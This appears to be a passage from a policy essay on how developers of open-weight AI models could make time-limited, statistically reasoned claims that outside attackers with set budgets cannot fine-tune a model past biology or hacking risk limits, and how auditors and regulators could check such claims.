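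> We released the weights of this model on March 1, 2027. We believe there is less than a 10 percent chance that, before September 1, 2027, anyone who spends up to $10 million on computing, staff and data will modify it so that it exceeds our published limits for biology or computer hacking. Three outside teams tried, with budgets of $40,000, $400,000 and $4 million. Scores rose by about 3 points with each tenfold increase in spending, and the best result was 15 points below the limit. We did not test for fraud or for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and we make no claim about them. We will withdraw this statement early if a new method closes half the gap.

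The $10 million here includes salaries and data, so the attacker is weaker than the one in SB 1047, who could spend that much on computing alone. The statement concerns test scores because nobody can reliably convert scores into dollars of damage. The developer would have to argue separately that a model scoring below the limits could not cause a critical harm.

The 10 percent is the hardest part to defend. Suppose that n independent teams each spend the full $10 million and fail. With 95 percent confidence, the chance that another such team would succeed could still be as high as

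> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If three teams each spend $10 million trying to make the model unsafe and all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the next team's chance of success is still 63 percent. To get that limit below 10 percent, the developer would need 29 failed attempts costing $290 million, nearly twice what the model in the example cost to train. Even then, the limit would apply to only one more attacker, not everyone who might try.

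The developer therefore has to argue from the trend. If a tenfold increase in spending adds 3 points, going from $4 million to $10 million should add a little over 1 point. The gap is 15 points, so an attacker would need a much better method, not just more money, to close it. The 10 percent is an estimate of the chance that somebody finds such a method in six months, or that the testers drew the wrong conclusion from the trend. The developer should present this estimate as a judgement and have outsiders make their own estimates before they see the developer's.

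The statement has an expiry date because methods of modifying models improve. The danger continues after the developer's claim expires, since copies of the model remain in use. When the date arrives, the developer should repeat the tests and either renew the statement or announce that it can't, which would at least warn people who defend computer networks. A court should not treat the date as the end of the developer's responsibility, or developers would choose early dates.

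If the gang's $9 million attack came within the six months and took the model past the hacking limit, the unlikely event would have happened, but the developer's statement would not have been dishonest. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but it protects developers whose claims were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The developer would lose that protection if it had hidden that a fourth team came within 2 points of the limit.

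Several kinds of outsiders could check such a statement. A government body such as AISI could repeat the most expensive test with its own staff. A group such as METR could review the method if the developer showed it the limits, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. An auditor like those Illinois will require could confirm that the teams were independent, that the money was spent and that the developer reported every bad result. The Illinois law lets auditors see unredacted documents but allows the developer to keep them on its premises, which is sensible when the evidence includes a model trained to be dangerous.

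After release, anyone with the skill and the money could test the claim too, because the weights are public. If a university team made the model unsafe for $50,000, that would show the developer was wrong. But by then criminals could have copied the model and the team's method, so the most demanding checks need to come before release.
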